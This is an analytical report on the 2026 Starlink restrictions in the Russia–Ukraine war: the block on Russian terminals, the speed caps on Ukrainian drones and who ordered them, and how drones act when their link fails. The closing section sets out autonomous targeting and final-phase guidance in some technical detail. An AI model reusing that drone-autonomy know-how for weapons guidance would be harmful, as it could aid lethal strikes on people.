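Beskrestnov wrote that the Russians had "a catastrophe" and that all command of their troops had collapsed. The Russian defence ministry said that its drone forces were as effective as before, and its head of communications said that only individual units had used Starlink, mainly to deceive the Ukrainians. Russian pro-war bloggers contradicted the ministry. One said that control had gone back to its 2022 level, and another said that most command posts had no video. The bloggers wanted Russia to win and had contacts at the front, so their complaints are better evidence than either government's statements.

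They describe an army that could still communicate, but more slowly and less safely. In *'Don't believe in fairy tales'* (Post, 2026), a Ukrainian deputy battalion commander said that Russian pilots now had to pass on information by radio, which he could intercept. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, expected inconvenience and inefficiency rather than a collapse of command. That forecast fits the later evidence better than Beskrestnov's verdict does.

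Ukrainian forces also attacked in the south on 8 and 9 February and retook more than 200 square kilometres in under a week by one estimate, or 49 by a more cautious one. In the second half of February, Ukraine gained more territory than it lost for the first time since 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

NATO officials credited the Starlink block, but it was one of several factors. Ukraine had moved large forces into the area. On 10 February, Russian authorities began slowing Telegram, the messaging app many Russian units used to share coordinates and drone footage. The slowdown came too late to have started the counterattacks, though it may have helped them continue. Russia's rate of advance had also been falling since November 2025, as the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 1, 2026* (2026) shows.

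Kyiv knew roughly when the terminals would stop working and could prepare an attack for that week. If it did, the gains came from both the block and the attack, and nobody can say how much the block would have achieved alone.

### The cost to Ukrainian users

The whitelist also disconnected some Ukrainian units. Beskrestnov said the problems affected soldiers who had been slow to register private terminals and the vast majority of users had registered in time, according to OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026). He was responsible for the policy, so he had reason to play down its failures. Soldiers complained that newly registered terminals would not reconnect, according to Meduza. Only about half of the roughly 200,000 terminals in Ukraine had come through official channels, which left many to register in three days.

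A consultant for a Ukrainian military charity told Malenko that other units had used the lull in drone attacks to evacuate their wounded.

The speed cap caused a more lasting problem, because registration did not remove it. The defence ministry said that even approved terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly. DroneXL reported at the end of January that SpaceX could lift the cap for terminals officially registered to Ukrainian brigades. In practice, the exemption came with Starshield accounts, which were few. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) describes a December 2024 contract that added 2,500 terminals to an earlier 500. The total of 3,000 was about 1.5% of the terminals in Ukraine. The measure against Russian drones thus left Ukraine's own fast drones dependent on these few accounts, which SpaceX slowed down in October.

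The speed limit meant to stop attack drones also disrupted Wi-Fi for train passengers. The Ukrainian railway company began selling satellite Wi-Fi on the train between Kyiv and Rakhiv for 120 hryvnias a day, and passengers complained that it kept failing. The news site 112.ua explains that Ukrainian trains run at 120 to 140 km/h, so they spend much of the journey above the limit.

### How long the effect lasted

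Russian soldiers first tried to get back onto Starlink. They offered Ukrainians money to register terminals in their own names, and Ukrainian officials said Russians were blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into doing the same. One Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. Ukrainian hackers set up fake registration services, collected data on about 2,400 Russian terminals, and took nearly $6,000 in fees from their owners.

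The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Stupak doubted that registered terminals would help Russian forces for long, because SpaceX could see that they were on the Russian side of the front, according to The Moscow Times' *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia’s War Effort?* (2026). Position alone is not quite enough to identify a Russian terminal, since Ukraine's strike drones also carry terminals over occupied territory. The length of stay helps distinguish them, because a drone's terminal is there for an hour or two, while one in a command post stays for weeks.

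Russia's substitutes were worse than Starlink. By 9 February it was delivering large numbers of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites, OSW reports. These satellites are geostationary, so the signal delay is long and the dishes are big. Front-line users complained to one Russian channel that wind and snow knocked the dish out of line, and that they needed an internet connection to look up the setup code. Other units went back to field telephones or built chains of Wi-Fi antennas, and Ukrainian drone crews hunted the men who climbed up to install the antennas.

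Stupak estimated that Russia would need about three months to find a technical solution. A Ukrainian drone commander guessed six months, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung expected no adequate replacement for three to five years. In June, more than four months after the block, a Ukrainian air defence commander said that Russia was flying BM-35s again, but over shorter distances than in January. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 20, 2026* (2026) includes his statement and also reports that Ukraine was now hitting moving targets far behind Russian lines. Ukraine's interceptor drones may account for some of the lost range, but the advantage in satellite-guided strikes had still passed from Russia to Ukraine within half a year.

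The block also removed a reason for Russia not to jam Starlink. While Russian units depended on the network, jamming it would have hurt them too. By July they were using powerful jammers against it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine’s drones* (2026).

Russia's long-term answer is Rassvet, its own network of satellites in low orbit, but it has gone badly. Thomas (2026) reports in *Russia’s Starlink rival falters as latest satellite batch stalls in low orbit* that none of the 16 satellites launched in July had reached the planned height of 550 km by the start of September. Yet in October Kirichenko (2026) wrote in *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying* that Russia was using the network to steer drones over the front. In November Ukrainian military intelligence said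 that Russia was using it for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*).

If those reports are right, Russia had a small and unreliable replacement within about nine months, sooner than the German forecast but later than Stupak's. Vivdych (2026), in *For years Ukraine could jam or switch off Russia's battlefield comms*, suggests that Rassvet may be the first Russian battlefield communications system that Ukraine can neither jam nor switch off. Kyiv could get Starlink switched off for Russian users by asking the American company that runs it, but Rassvet's operator is Russian.

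## The speed limits on Ukrainian drones since October 2026

Eight months after SpaceX disconnected Russia's terminals, Ukraine's fastest drones began to lose their connections. On the night of 13 to 14 October 2026, terminals on Starshield accounts started cutting out above 160 km/h. The limit disappeared on 24 October, returned around 10 November, and was still in force over Russian-occupied territory in late November. Soldiers and officials have described its effects in some detail, but it is much less clear who ordered it, because the people who should know have contradicted each other.

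### Ten days in October

Serhii Sternenko, an activist and former defence ministry adviser, reported the failures early on 14 October, according to NV. The 7th Rapid Reaction Corps, which was fighting in the south-east, told Reuters that its units had cancelled some missions, The Straits Times reported.

The first day seems to have been worse than the nine that followed. Ukrainian officials initially said that terminals had stopped working on fast-moving objects. A person in the defence ministry told Reuters that by 15 October the terminals worked in motion again, but only up to 160 km/h (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). The corps's account of dropouts at 110 to 120 km/h also dates from the first day, so it may describe worse conditions before the limit settled at 160 km/h.

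This partial recovery would help explain why units disagreed about how long the trouble lasted. Yevhen Karas commands the 413th regiment, which flies both short-range and deep-strike drones. In AP's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine's forces* (2026), he said that the shutdown "lasted only one day", and other units also reported normal connections by 15 October. Crews whose drones cruise at 130 km/h would have had trouble for one day, and those whose drones fly at 300 km/h would have had trouble for ten.

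President Donald Trump's statements about the service did not match other accounts of how it was working. On 16 October he said that it was "the same as it's always been", and on 22 October he said of Musk that "he put it back". A senior European official said the same day that the cap was still about 160 km/h, according to ABC News' *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access* (2026). On 23 October Beskrestnov, now an adviser to Zelenskyy, saw no sign that SpaceX had lifted the limit. He knew of isolated cases in which terminals worked slightly above it, which he attributed to SpaceX's algorithm or to particular operating conditions, according to Arhirova's *'It wasn’t me, and I don’t think it was Elon'* (2026). Sternenko also called the service unstable that day, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Starlink and Starshield remain unstable in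 Ukraine despite Trump’s claim* (2026).

The evidence for 24 October is better because it includes a measurement. Defence Minister Yevhenii Khmara said the ministry's monitoring systems had recorded stable connections on objects travelling faster than 400 km/h, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026). That speed is two and a half times the cap, so loose enforcement cannot explain the connections.

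People disagreed about what had ended the restriction. *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (Ravid, 2026) reports that the ministry credited "direct dialogue" and Zelenskyy's firm stance. Zelenskyy himself credited media attention. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had agreed to lift the limits. European customers had also complained. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, publicly asked Musk whether he was again using his products for political purposes, and the Ukrainian defence expert Oleh Katkov told NV that Europe's paid subscriptions gave it "a very solid lever". Musk and the White House came under all this pressure at the same time, so the way the restriction ended does not show which of them had imposed it.

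### The limit returns in November

On 12 November Zelenskyy said that the limit had been back for several days. On 14 November the American journalist Nick Schifrin quoted Denys Sienik, Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington, as saying that the restrictions had lasted five consecutive days, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *SpaceX blames Starshield speed limits in Ukraine on ‘technical issue’* (2026). That puts the start at about 10 November, when American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators were due to meet in Abu Dhabi.

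In November, reports usually gave the limit as 161 km/h (e.g. Zoria, 2026, *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*). This is the same limit as in October, since both figures are rounded from 100 mph, the cap on some civilian plans.

The area covered by the speed limit had changed, however. In October, the limit slowed drones over Ukrainian-held land too. Schifrin said the November restrictions applied along the front line and in occupied territory. By 27 November, a senior member of the Ukrainian military was telling Myronyshena that they applied only over occupied territory. Zelenskyy had told the BBC much the same in an interview published the day before.

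Two and a half weeks after the limit returned, it had already lasted longer than in October. Ukraine's allies could not say exactly what the restrictions were. The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO confused about what is going on with Starshield in Ukraine* (2026) reports that a senior NATO official called the situation "ambiguous and confusing" on 1 December. The official said that Starlink and Starshield had faced different restrictions at different times and in different regions. A unit's complaint about "Starlink" therefore does not show which service failed or which restriction caused the failure.

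### What happened to middle strikes

The limits disrupted middle strikes most. The 7th Corps told NV that the drones used for them have to accelerate to high speed after launch. With an unstable link, crews either could not launch the drones or could not steer them to their targets, which include the sites in occupied territory from which Russia launches missiles and drones.

Ukraine also reported that some drones stopped in mid-flight and fell out of the sky, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine*. Karas said that his regiment had lost drones because the connection failed, but he put the damage at "several drones and other systems". An officer of the Azov brigade near Dobropillia said that some tasks had slowed slightly, "but not critically", and that his men were working around the problem. His unit's fixed positions, which a speed limit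 would not be expected to affect, had no trouble.

Accounts from November describe worse disruption. A Ukrainian official claimed that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of the renewed limit (Katola, 2026). Two weeks later, one of Myronyshena's military sources said that some missions had suffered extremely high drone losses and the military had called off others. The FP-2, one of the larger middle-strike drones, was among those affected.

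The 100% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many missions crews attempted or what counted as failure. It cannot be true of every flight on a Starshield account throughout November, because the later source described heavy losses on *some* missions, which implies that others got through. The official may have meant fast flights over occupied territory in the first few days, before crews learned to fly below the limit, in which case both accounts could be accurate.

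Ukraine could measure the limit's effect much better than anyone can from these quotations. The limit was on for ten days, off for about seventeen, and then on again, and the same army flew similar drones before and after each change. If losses per mission rose in mid-October, fell after 24 October and rose again around 10 November, bad weather or a Russian offensive would be an unlikely explanation. The February block can't be tested this way because SpaceX imposed it once and never lifted it. Ukraine presumably has the loss figures but does not seem to have published them, and it has good military reasons to keep them from Russia.

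There also appears to be no public count of middle strikes to compare with the 130 that analysts recorded against Russian logistics vehicles in May. Ukraine probably lost drones and missions because of the limit in both periods, but it is not known whether the limit reduced the campaign by a tenth or by half.

### Interceptors and jet-powered drones

The limit is also a problem for interceptor drones. Katola gives a top speed of 600 km/h for the Geran-5, Russia's jet-powered attack drone. An interceptor held to 160 km/h cannot catch it from behind, but one that started in the right place could still hit it from the front.

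An interceptor slower than its target can reach it only if it launches from ahead of the target and close enough to its path. If the attacker flies straight at speed *V* and is a distance *d* from the launch site when the interceptor takes off at speed *v*, the site must be within *d* × *v*/*V* of that path. For an attacker 20 km away and flying at 600 km/h, this distance is 5.3 km for an interceptor at the capped speed of 160 km/h, and would be 13.3 km for one at 400 km/h.

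One launch site would therefore cover a corridor about 11 km wide instead of 27, and Ukraine would need two and a half times as many sites to cover the same width. These widths are best cases, since they assume that the interceptor takes off instantly and the pilot steers perfectly. Many interceptors probably cannot reach 400 km/h either; that is only a speed at which Ukraine's defence ministry found the link stable. Any speed limit below what the interceptor can fly narrows the corridor in the same proportion.

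The older propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 180 km/h, so a capped interceptor can meet it from a wide range of positions ahead of it. But the pilot gets only one attempt, because an interceptor flying at 160 km/h cannot catch up after a miss. Only some interceptors depend on a satellite link, so The New Voice of Ukraine exaggerates in writing that the October limit prevented Ukraine from using them.

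Zelenskyy also said in mid-October that a massive Russian drone attack had exploited the Starlink problems, according to a headline in NV. Russia could have noticed the failures, which Ukrainian officials were discussing openly by 14 October. But it launches large attacks regularly and has to prepare them in advance, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

### How a limit over occupied land could weaken air defence elsewhere

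Zelenskyy said in November that the restrictions were undermining the defence of Ukraine's energy infrastructure. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports his view that a speed cap over occupied land keeps interceptors from catching jet-powered Shaheds. This is puzzling because an interceptor defending a power station in central Ukraine flies over Ukrainian-held land. If the November limit applied only over occupied territory, that interceptor should have kept its link at any speed.

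Crews may be sending interceptors over occupied land to intercept attacking drones earlier. A drone flying at 600 km/h covers 10 km a minute, so it reaches a target 40 km behind the front four minutes after crossing the line. Engaging it 30 km beyond the front would gain another three minutes. An interceptor flying at 400 km/h covers those 30 km in four and a half minutes, but one limited to 160 km/h needs more than 11. Unless its crew launched it very early, the slower interceptor would arrive after the attacking drone had passed.

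The restricted area may also extend past the front line into Ukrainian-held territory. Euronews reported that the renewed limits were disrupting interceptions "across the front line", and Schifrin included the front line in the restricted area. If the limits were applied by coverage cell, or from a map made before a Ukrainian advance, they would also slow some drones on the Ukrainian side.

These two explanations together could account for much of the trouble near the front, but not for the trouble around Kyiv. Failed middle strikes could add to the trouble there, because if Ukraine destroys fewer launch sites in occupied territory, Russia can launch more drones, and interceptors everywhere have more to stop. This effect would build up over weeks, so it fits Zelenskyy's late-November complaints better than those of 12 November, when the limit was only a few days old.

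Some of the puzzle may come from combining statements about different dates, since the restrictions could have covered a wider area on 12 November than on 27 November. Kyiv also has a reason to emphasise interceptors. Musk objects to offensive use of Starlink but accepts defensive use, and members of Congress will more readily defend a drone that protects a power station than one that blows up a fuel depot. Ukrainian officials would therefore probably emphasise interceptors even if strike drones had suffered far more, though this doesn't make their claim false. Logs showing where interceptors lost their links would settle how much each explanation contributes.

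### The case for an order from the White House

On 15 October two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order had come from inside the White House. They said Defense Department leaders had received a message that Starshield service for Ukraine's military needed to be slowed. They did not say who had made the decision or who was responsible for carrying it out. A senior Ukrainian official said Kyiv had called the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department on 14 and 15 October and learned that it was a White House decision.

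This version of events fits the timing and the military's role as Starshield's main customer. It would explain why SpaceX limited the speed of drones on accounts that had been allowed fast flight for almost two years. But Reuters described its sources as briefed on the matter, so they may not have seen the message themselves. The Ukrainian official's statement adds little evidence if the American who told Kyiv was relying on the same briefing.

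The first denial covered only the president. A senior US official told Reuters, "No such request was ever made by the president." The White House did not answer when Reuters asked whether someone else in the administration had made it. Trump's statement, "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon", also does not rule out a request by an aide.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied much more. *Trump isn't out to hurt Ukraine, Rubio tells Zelensky* (Ravid, 2026) quotes him telling reporters on 20 October, "No change was ordered. It is not true that we restricted it." The next day, in India, he said nobody in the administration had directed the slowdown and suggested Musk might have been involved. Rubio and Reuters' sources cannot both be right, though he could have been sincere if nobody had told him about the message. His denial does not rule out the restriction itself, since SpaceX could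 have imposed it without a government order.

Vice President JD Vance came closer to supporting Reuters' account. When asked on 22 October about Musk's role, he said it was understandable that the head of a private company would not want to get in the middle of a war without direction from the US government. He added, "I don't think this is about Elon." The Associated Press took this as a hint that the White House and Musk had co-ordinated. That reading is reasonable, but Vance did not say that anyone had given an order, and he could also have been defending Musk's caution in general.

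### The case for a decision by Musk

Musk wrote on 15 October that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limits on speed or use were up to the military or the president. Ten days later, he said that SpaceX had closed a gap in its civilian service, Starlink, that allowed lethal Ukrainian drone strikes (Carter, 2026, *Musk says SpaceX closed Starlink ‘loophole’*). By early December, according to Vivdych, he was saying that he had restricted only Starlink.

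These statements are consistent if Musk restricted Starlink and someone in government restricted Starshield. But the loophole does not explain what happened to the fast drones. Beskrestnov said the October limit affected the military-grade service, and ordinary terminals in Ukraine had been under a much lower cap since February. The fast drones also got their speed back on the day Musk said SpaceX had simply enforced its terms. If those drones had depended on the loophole and SpaceX had closed it for good, they should have stayed slow.

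Musk's explanation could still be true if SpaceX meant to change only the Starlink accounts, changed the Starshield accounts by mistake, and corrected this on 24 October. That would explain why the limit was the civilian figure of 100 mph and why there was no warning. But it is hard to see why SpaceX would take ten days to correct the mistake while governments on two continents were complaining, or why it would make the same mistake in November over a different area.

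Other reports blame Musk more directly. On 20 October, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that a decision by Musk had led to the restrictions. The Telegraph reported that he had personally initiated them. Trump's remark that "he put it back" also implies that Musk could lift the limit himself. According to Ravid, Trump denied on 23 October that he had spoken to Musk, but said he would if the system was still restricted. If the limit were purely a government order, Trump could have withdrawn it through the Pentagon.

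These reports, like those of Reuters, rely on unnamed sources. Administration officials had an interest in blaming Musk, and SpaceX had an interest in blaming the administration, but readers can't tell which side any of the sources were on.

The reports that Musk made the decision could be consistent with Reuters' account. Musk could have proposed the limit, and a White House official could have agreed to it and told the Pentagon. Or an official could have asked for it, and Musk could have chosen to comply. In either case, some sources would remember Musk's decision and others would remember a message from the White House.

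### The terms of service and the "technical issue"

Carter reported on 20 October that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had denied the administration was involved and pointed to Starshield's terms of service. Outsiders cannot check his account because the terms that apply to Ukraine are unpublished. The terms might give SpaceX the right to slow the drones, but they would fully explain the timing only if either the terms or Ukraine's conduct changed in mid-October, changed back on 24 October and changed again in November. No official has described any such changes.

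In November, SpaceX first said, "There has been no change," according to Katola. Within about a day, Schifrin reported that the company had told Ukraine it was a technical issue. The two statements are consistent if SpaceX meant that its policy had not changed but something had gone wrong in applying it.

An ordinary fault does not explain why the link keeps failing at 100 mph over one side's territory. Someone could have set a speed rule there by mistake, but Ukraine had raised the problem with SpaceX by 14 November, and the limit was still there on 27 November. SpaceX had corrected the October problem, whatever its cause, so it presumably knew how to correct this one. Even if the second limit began as an accident, leaving it in place became a decision at some point.

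The November boundary also looks like a deliberate adjustment. Ukraine had complained loudly in October that the limit was grounding interceptors. A limit over occupied land alone would spare most interceptors and still slow most middle strikes, which roughly matches Musk's distinction between defensive and offensive use. The senior Ukrainian soldier who spoke to Myronyshena concluded that there had "clearly been a political decision". The pattern is better evidence that someone made a decision than that the decision was political, because an American official who wanted to reduce attacks on Russian forces would choose the same boundary as a company owner who disliked offensive strikes.

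There may also have been two decisions. NATO described different restrictions on the two services at different times, which would fit Musk changing Starlink and someone else separately changing Starshield. In that case, several of the people contradicting each other could be telling the truth about different events.

### Pressure over the refinery strikes

The main evidence for a political motive is what happened in the days before the first limit. Trump blamed Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries for high energy prices ahead of the midterm elections, and he wanted the attacks to stop. Experts told Reuters that the main cause of the high prices was the war with Iran, which had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner told Ukrainian officials that Washington was frustrated that the attacks had continued despite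 repeated requests to stop. Trump then announced a deal under which Russia would supply more than 2.25 million barrels of diesel to the United States and other markets. Zelenskyy called it "weak", and Trump called for elections in Ukraine. The speed limit came within five days of the Miami meeting.

Zelenskyy saw the speed limits as retaliation by Trump and Musk for his refusal to stop the refinery strikes. Other American support was also faltering. Officials had threatened to stop sharing intelligence about Russian missile launches, and Ukraine had received no advance warning of some ballistic missile attacks. Rubio told Zelenskyy that technical failures were to blame for the missing warnings, and said any delay in delivering Patriot interceptors would be due to America's own needs. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but Ukraine's suspicion is understandable because so many faults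 and shortages coincided with the dispute over the refinery strikes.

The October limit could not directly stop the refinery strikes, because the drones that fly to the refineries do not use Starlink. Ukraine kept hitting targets deep inside Russia while the limit was in force, including an electronics plant in Oryol on 23 October. If the limit was meant to influence Kyiv, it worked as a penalty on middle strikes and air defence instead. Leverage normally works this way, but nobody can infer the motive for the limit from its effects.

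The November dates suggest a different motive. The midterm elections had passed on 3 November, which removed one reason to worry about fuel prices. Senior Ukrainian officials told the Financial Times that the United States might be using the limit to pressure Kyiv during the Abu Dhabi talks on 10 and 11 November. The start date fits this well, but the limit outlasted the talks, so any such pressure must have been about the wider negotiations.

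The timing also does not show whether Trump requested the restriction or Musk acted on his own. Musk had publicly endorsed Trump's position in the quarrel with Zelenskyy, according to NV, so he had a political reason to act even without a request. He may also have been reacting to Ukrainian delegations and members of Congress, who were asking for wider Starlink coverage when the restriction came.

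### The inquiries in Congress

On 19 October Zelenskyy asked a bipartisan group of senators to press the administration over its support for Ukraine. Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, then led the nine senators who asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the restrictions. Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, announced his own inquiry.

The inspector general may have sent the nine senators to the wrong office by referring them to the Air Force. Reuters' sources said the message went to leaders of the Defense Department, which an inspector general for the whole department could check. The Air Force can say whether anyone told its contract managers to change Ukraine's service, but it may know nothing about a message that reached the defence secretary's staff and went from there to SpaceX. *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine* (Bellini, 2026) reports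 that when the limits returned, senators were still demanding to know who had ordered them. By early December, no inquiry had publicly named anyone.

Field reports are strongest on what crews can observe. In two separate periods, Ukrainian units lost the link above a consistent speed. Between those periods, the ministry recorded fast-moving objects staying connected. Commanders on different parts of the front described cancelled missions and lost drones, and even those who played down the damage agreed that the limit existed. It is reasonable to treat the restriction as established and its harm to middle strikes as real but unmeasured. Harm to air defence is likely, but less certain for November than for October.

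Those observations can't show who gave the order, because a pilot sees the same frozen picture whether a White House aide or Musk ordered the limit or an engineer set it by mistake. Most likely, someone chose to impose the limit and SpaceX applied it. The White House was probably involved in October, but the evidence that it was involved in November is thinner. A record of the message to the Pentagon, or SpaceX's log of who changed the settings, would be stronger evidence than another month of reports from the front.

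## What a drone does when its link fails

Cutting a drone's connection stops a strike only if the drone still needs a person to find the target or steer towards it. If the drone can finish the attack alone, the strike goes ahead, and the pilot and others can no longer call it off. The outcome depends on software that the drone's maker or crew set up before launch, and SpaceX has no obvious way of knowing what that software will do.

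When the link dropped in October 2026, some Ukrainian drones fell out of the sky, while those of the 7th Corps "kept moving" through gaps of up to 20 seconds, according to The Straits Times. An ordinary autopilot can hold a winged drone on its last heading for 20 seconds, so the corps's drones didn't need advanced software to survive the gaps. The drones that fell may have had no programmed response to a lost link, or may have been programmed to end the flight after too long without a signal.

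### Four ways to handle a lost link

A drone that loses its link can turn back or destroy itself. Civilian camera drones usually turn back, but this works poorly for an attack drone. A drone with enough energy to fly 230 km, roughly the range reported for a Molniya with Starlink, can get home only if the link fails in the first 115 km. If it does get home, it brings a live warhead back to the people who launched it. Makers of one-way drones therefore have good reason to prefer a crash or a self-destruct charge, although the wreckage then lands wherever the link failed.

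A drone can also circle and wait for the connection to come back. This works for a short fault, but if the link failed because of a provider's rule, the drone may circle until its battery runs out. Under a speed cap, it should instead slow down, because the link returns below the limit. At a geofence, it should turn back. If a geofence stopped the Ukrainian boats off Sevastopol in 2022, reversing a short distance might have reconnected them. A drone's computer could in principle read the terminal's alerts, such as "moving too fast", and respond accordingly. Its designers would then rely on SpaceX, which writes those alerts, to describe the problem correctly.

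The drone may instead carry on to a target that a person has already chosen. To hit a building or a parked aircraft, it needs only coordinates and a way to navigate. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bombers at their bases in Russia with drones it had smuggled in on lorries. The SBU said afterwards that some drones lost their signal, switched to software that followed a planned route, and set off their warheads automatically on reaching the chosen target. This is the SBU's account of its own operation, and the SBU did not say how many drones did this.

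Carrying on is much less reliable against a moving target. If the link fails five minutes before the drone arrives, a lorry travelling at 60 km/h could be anywhere within 5 km of its last position, an area of about 79 square kilometres. If the lorry stays on the same road, it could be anywhere along a 10 km stretch. The drone would have to search for a lorry when it got there, and it might find a different one from the one the pilot had picked.

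Finally, a drone can search for a target on its own. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of the V2U, a Russian drone that has reportedly selected and attacked targets without an operator since February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence has examined wrecked V2Us. A wreck can show that the drone carried a camera and a computer able to recognise vehicles, but it is much harder to confirm from it that the computer picked the target on a particular flight.

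Post noted that in 2025 nobody trusted Ukraine's own drones to identify targets either. So it was technically feasible for drones to search for targets on their own well before armies were comfortable relying on them to do it.

### How far final-phase guidance reaches

Final-phase guidance is the most common compromise. The pilot finds the target on the video and marks it. The drone no longer needs the link after that, because the software keeps the target in the centre of the picture until the drone hits it.

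The Ukrainian group WarBirds set up such strikes from three kilometres away in 2025, as Post described. Simpler systems take over only in the last few hundred metres. The limit on distance comes largely from the camera. With a camera 1,280 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, a lorry 8 metres long, seen from the side, covers about 20 pixels at 500 metres but only three at 3 km. Software can follow three pixels against a plain background, but it will easily lose them among trees or other vehicles. A sixfold zoom would bring the lorry back to about 20 pixels, but the camera would see much less of the surroundings.

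The same limit affects the pilot's judgement. At 3 km, a target looks like a smudge unless the pilot zooms in. If the pilot marks it without zooming in, the strike still has a human in the loop, but that person had little information about what they were choosing.

Reported success rates are high, though they come with little detail. Bondar (2025) wrote in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper for the American think tank CSIS, that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. If each attempt is independent, a crew that wants a 90% chance of at least one hit has to send 15 drones at a success rate of 15%, but only two at 75%.

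Those figures are rough ranges from the field, not results of a controlled trial. They mostly concern small drones near the front, where jamming breaks the radio link in the last few hundred metres. A middle-strike drone on a satellite link has a much better connection to begin with, so final-phase guidance should help it less. A "hit" means that the drone reached the object the pilot marked, whether or not that object was a legitimate target.

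A provider's power to stop a strike depends more on how far from the target the software takes over than on the software's success rate. A drone flying 150 km at 160 km/h is in the air for about 56 minutes. If the pilot marks the target 3 km out, the software guides the drone for only the last 68 seconds. Cutting the link during the first 55 minutes would still prevent the strike, unless the drone has some other way to continue. Final-phase guidance therefore only slightly reduces SpaceX's power to stop an attack, provided that SpaceX cuts the link early.

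During those last 68 seconds, the link is mainly useful for calling off the attack. A bus at 50 km/h covers more than 900 metres in that time, so one that was well out of the camera's view when the pilot marked the lorry could be beside it when the drone arrives. A pilot with a working link might steer the drone into a field, but if the link has failed, the drone hits the lorry anyway.

A speed cap can unintentionally cut a drone's link after the drone no longer needs it. A crew could fly the whole route just below the limit, mark the target, and then let the drone dive at full speed. The dive would exceed the cap and the connection would drop, but the strike would still succeed. The cap would only prevent the crew from aborting it.

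### When a cut stops the strike

The table crosses these four designs with the three things a provider can do. "Provider" includes any government that gives SpaceX its orders.

| If the link fails, the drone | Refusal before launch | Cut in flight | Degraded link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns or self-destructs | No strike; the provider decided last | No strike; the provider decided last | Strike likely if the software tolerates short gaps, and the pilot decided last; otherwise no strike, and the provider did |
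| Circles and waits | No strike; the provider decided last | No strike unless the link returns in time; the provider decided last, or the pilot if it does return | Strike likely but late; the pilot decided last |
| Continues to a chosen target | Strike on a fixed target; the planner who chose it decided last. No strike if a pilot has to find the target; the provider decided last | Strike if someone had already chosen the target; that person decided last and can no longer abort. Otherwise no strike; the provider decided last | Strike likely; the pilot decided last, perhaps from a poor picture |
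| Searches alone | Strike possible; a commander decided to launch, and software picked the target | Strike possible; a commander decided to launch, and software picked the target | Strike possible; the pilot decided last while the picture held, or software picked the target during a gap |

The table does not account for the army switching to another weapon or link. After a refusal, the army has time to do both, so "no strike" in that column means only that this drone does not make the attack.

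SpaceX can stop a strike by cutting the link if the drone gives up or waits when the link fails. If the drone has final-phase guidance, SpaceX can stop the strike only until the pilot marks the target. It can't stop a drone that can search for targets on its own, and cutting the link may make the result worse, because software then picks the target without a person to choose or reject it.

SpaceX would not know how a particular drone behaves without a link, so the same cut could bring one drone down in a field and leave another searching for a lorry to attack. To prevent a particular strike, a provider would have to ask what that drone would do and trust the answer.

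SpaceX could also prevent some attacks by drones that carry no Starlink terminal. The crew of a strike drone controlled by radio or optical fibre may depend on video from a reconnaissance drone to find a target, and would lose that video if SpaceX interrupted the reconnaissance drone's link. Militarnyi reports that on 14 October drones of different types and units lost their connections at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h. Kirill Lyukov, who runs the drone department at the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian military charity, told Militarnyi that at least three units regularly lost the link at 75 km/h. A threshold that low would affect many reconnaissance drones, as Marszałkowski pointed out.

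This indirect power is weaker than control of the strike drone's own link, because the crew can use an older position, send another scout or wait for the picture to return. The low thresholds also seem to have lasted only a day or so.

### Refinery strikes without Starlink

Because Starlink does not work inside Russia, Ukraine had to build its campaign against oil refineries without it, so SpaceX has no veto over those strikes. The drones can do without a satellite link because a refinery does not move. Planners can pick the target from photographs and load its coordinates and a route before launch, so nobody has to find it during the flight. The drone still has to navigate while Russia jams satellite positioning, and the weather, air defences or its own errors may bring it down.

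Reuters' report in The Straits Times says only that these drones use "other means of communication", so at least some of them probably send or receive something in flight. If a pilot steers one over another network, the power to stop the strike belongs to whoever runs that network. If the link carries only position reports or a new route, the drone could probably finish the attack without it. The details are presumably secret.

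When a drone flies to preloaded coordinates, the human decision to strike comes before launch. At, say, 180 km/h, a 1,000 km flight takes about five and a half hours, so the decision is at least that old when the drone arrives. A target such as a storage tank will still be there, but the planner cannot know whether a night shift will be working beside it. Without a link, nobody can recall the drone if the two sides agree to a ceasefire during the flight.

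Such a strike still has a human in the loop in the usual sense, even if nobody is watching when the weapon hits. The term means that a person chose the target, however long ago they last looked at it. Armies have fired cruise missiles at fixed targets on this basis for decades.

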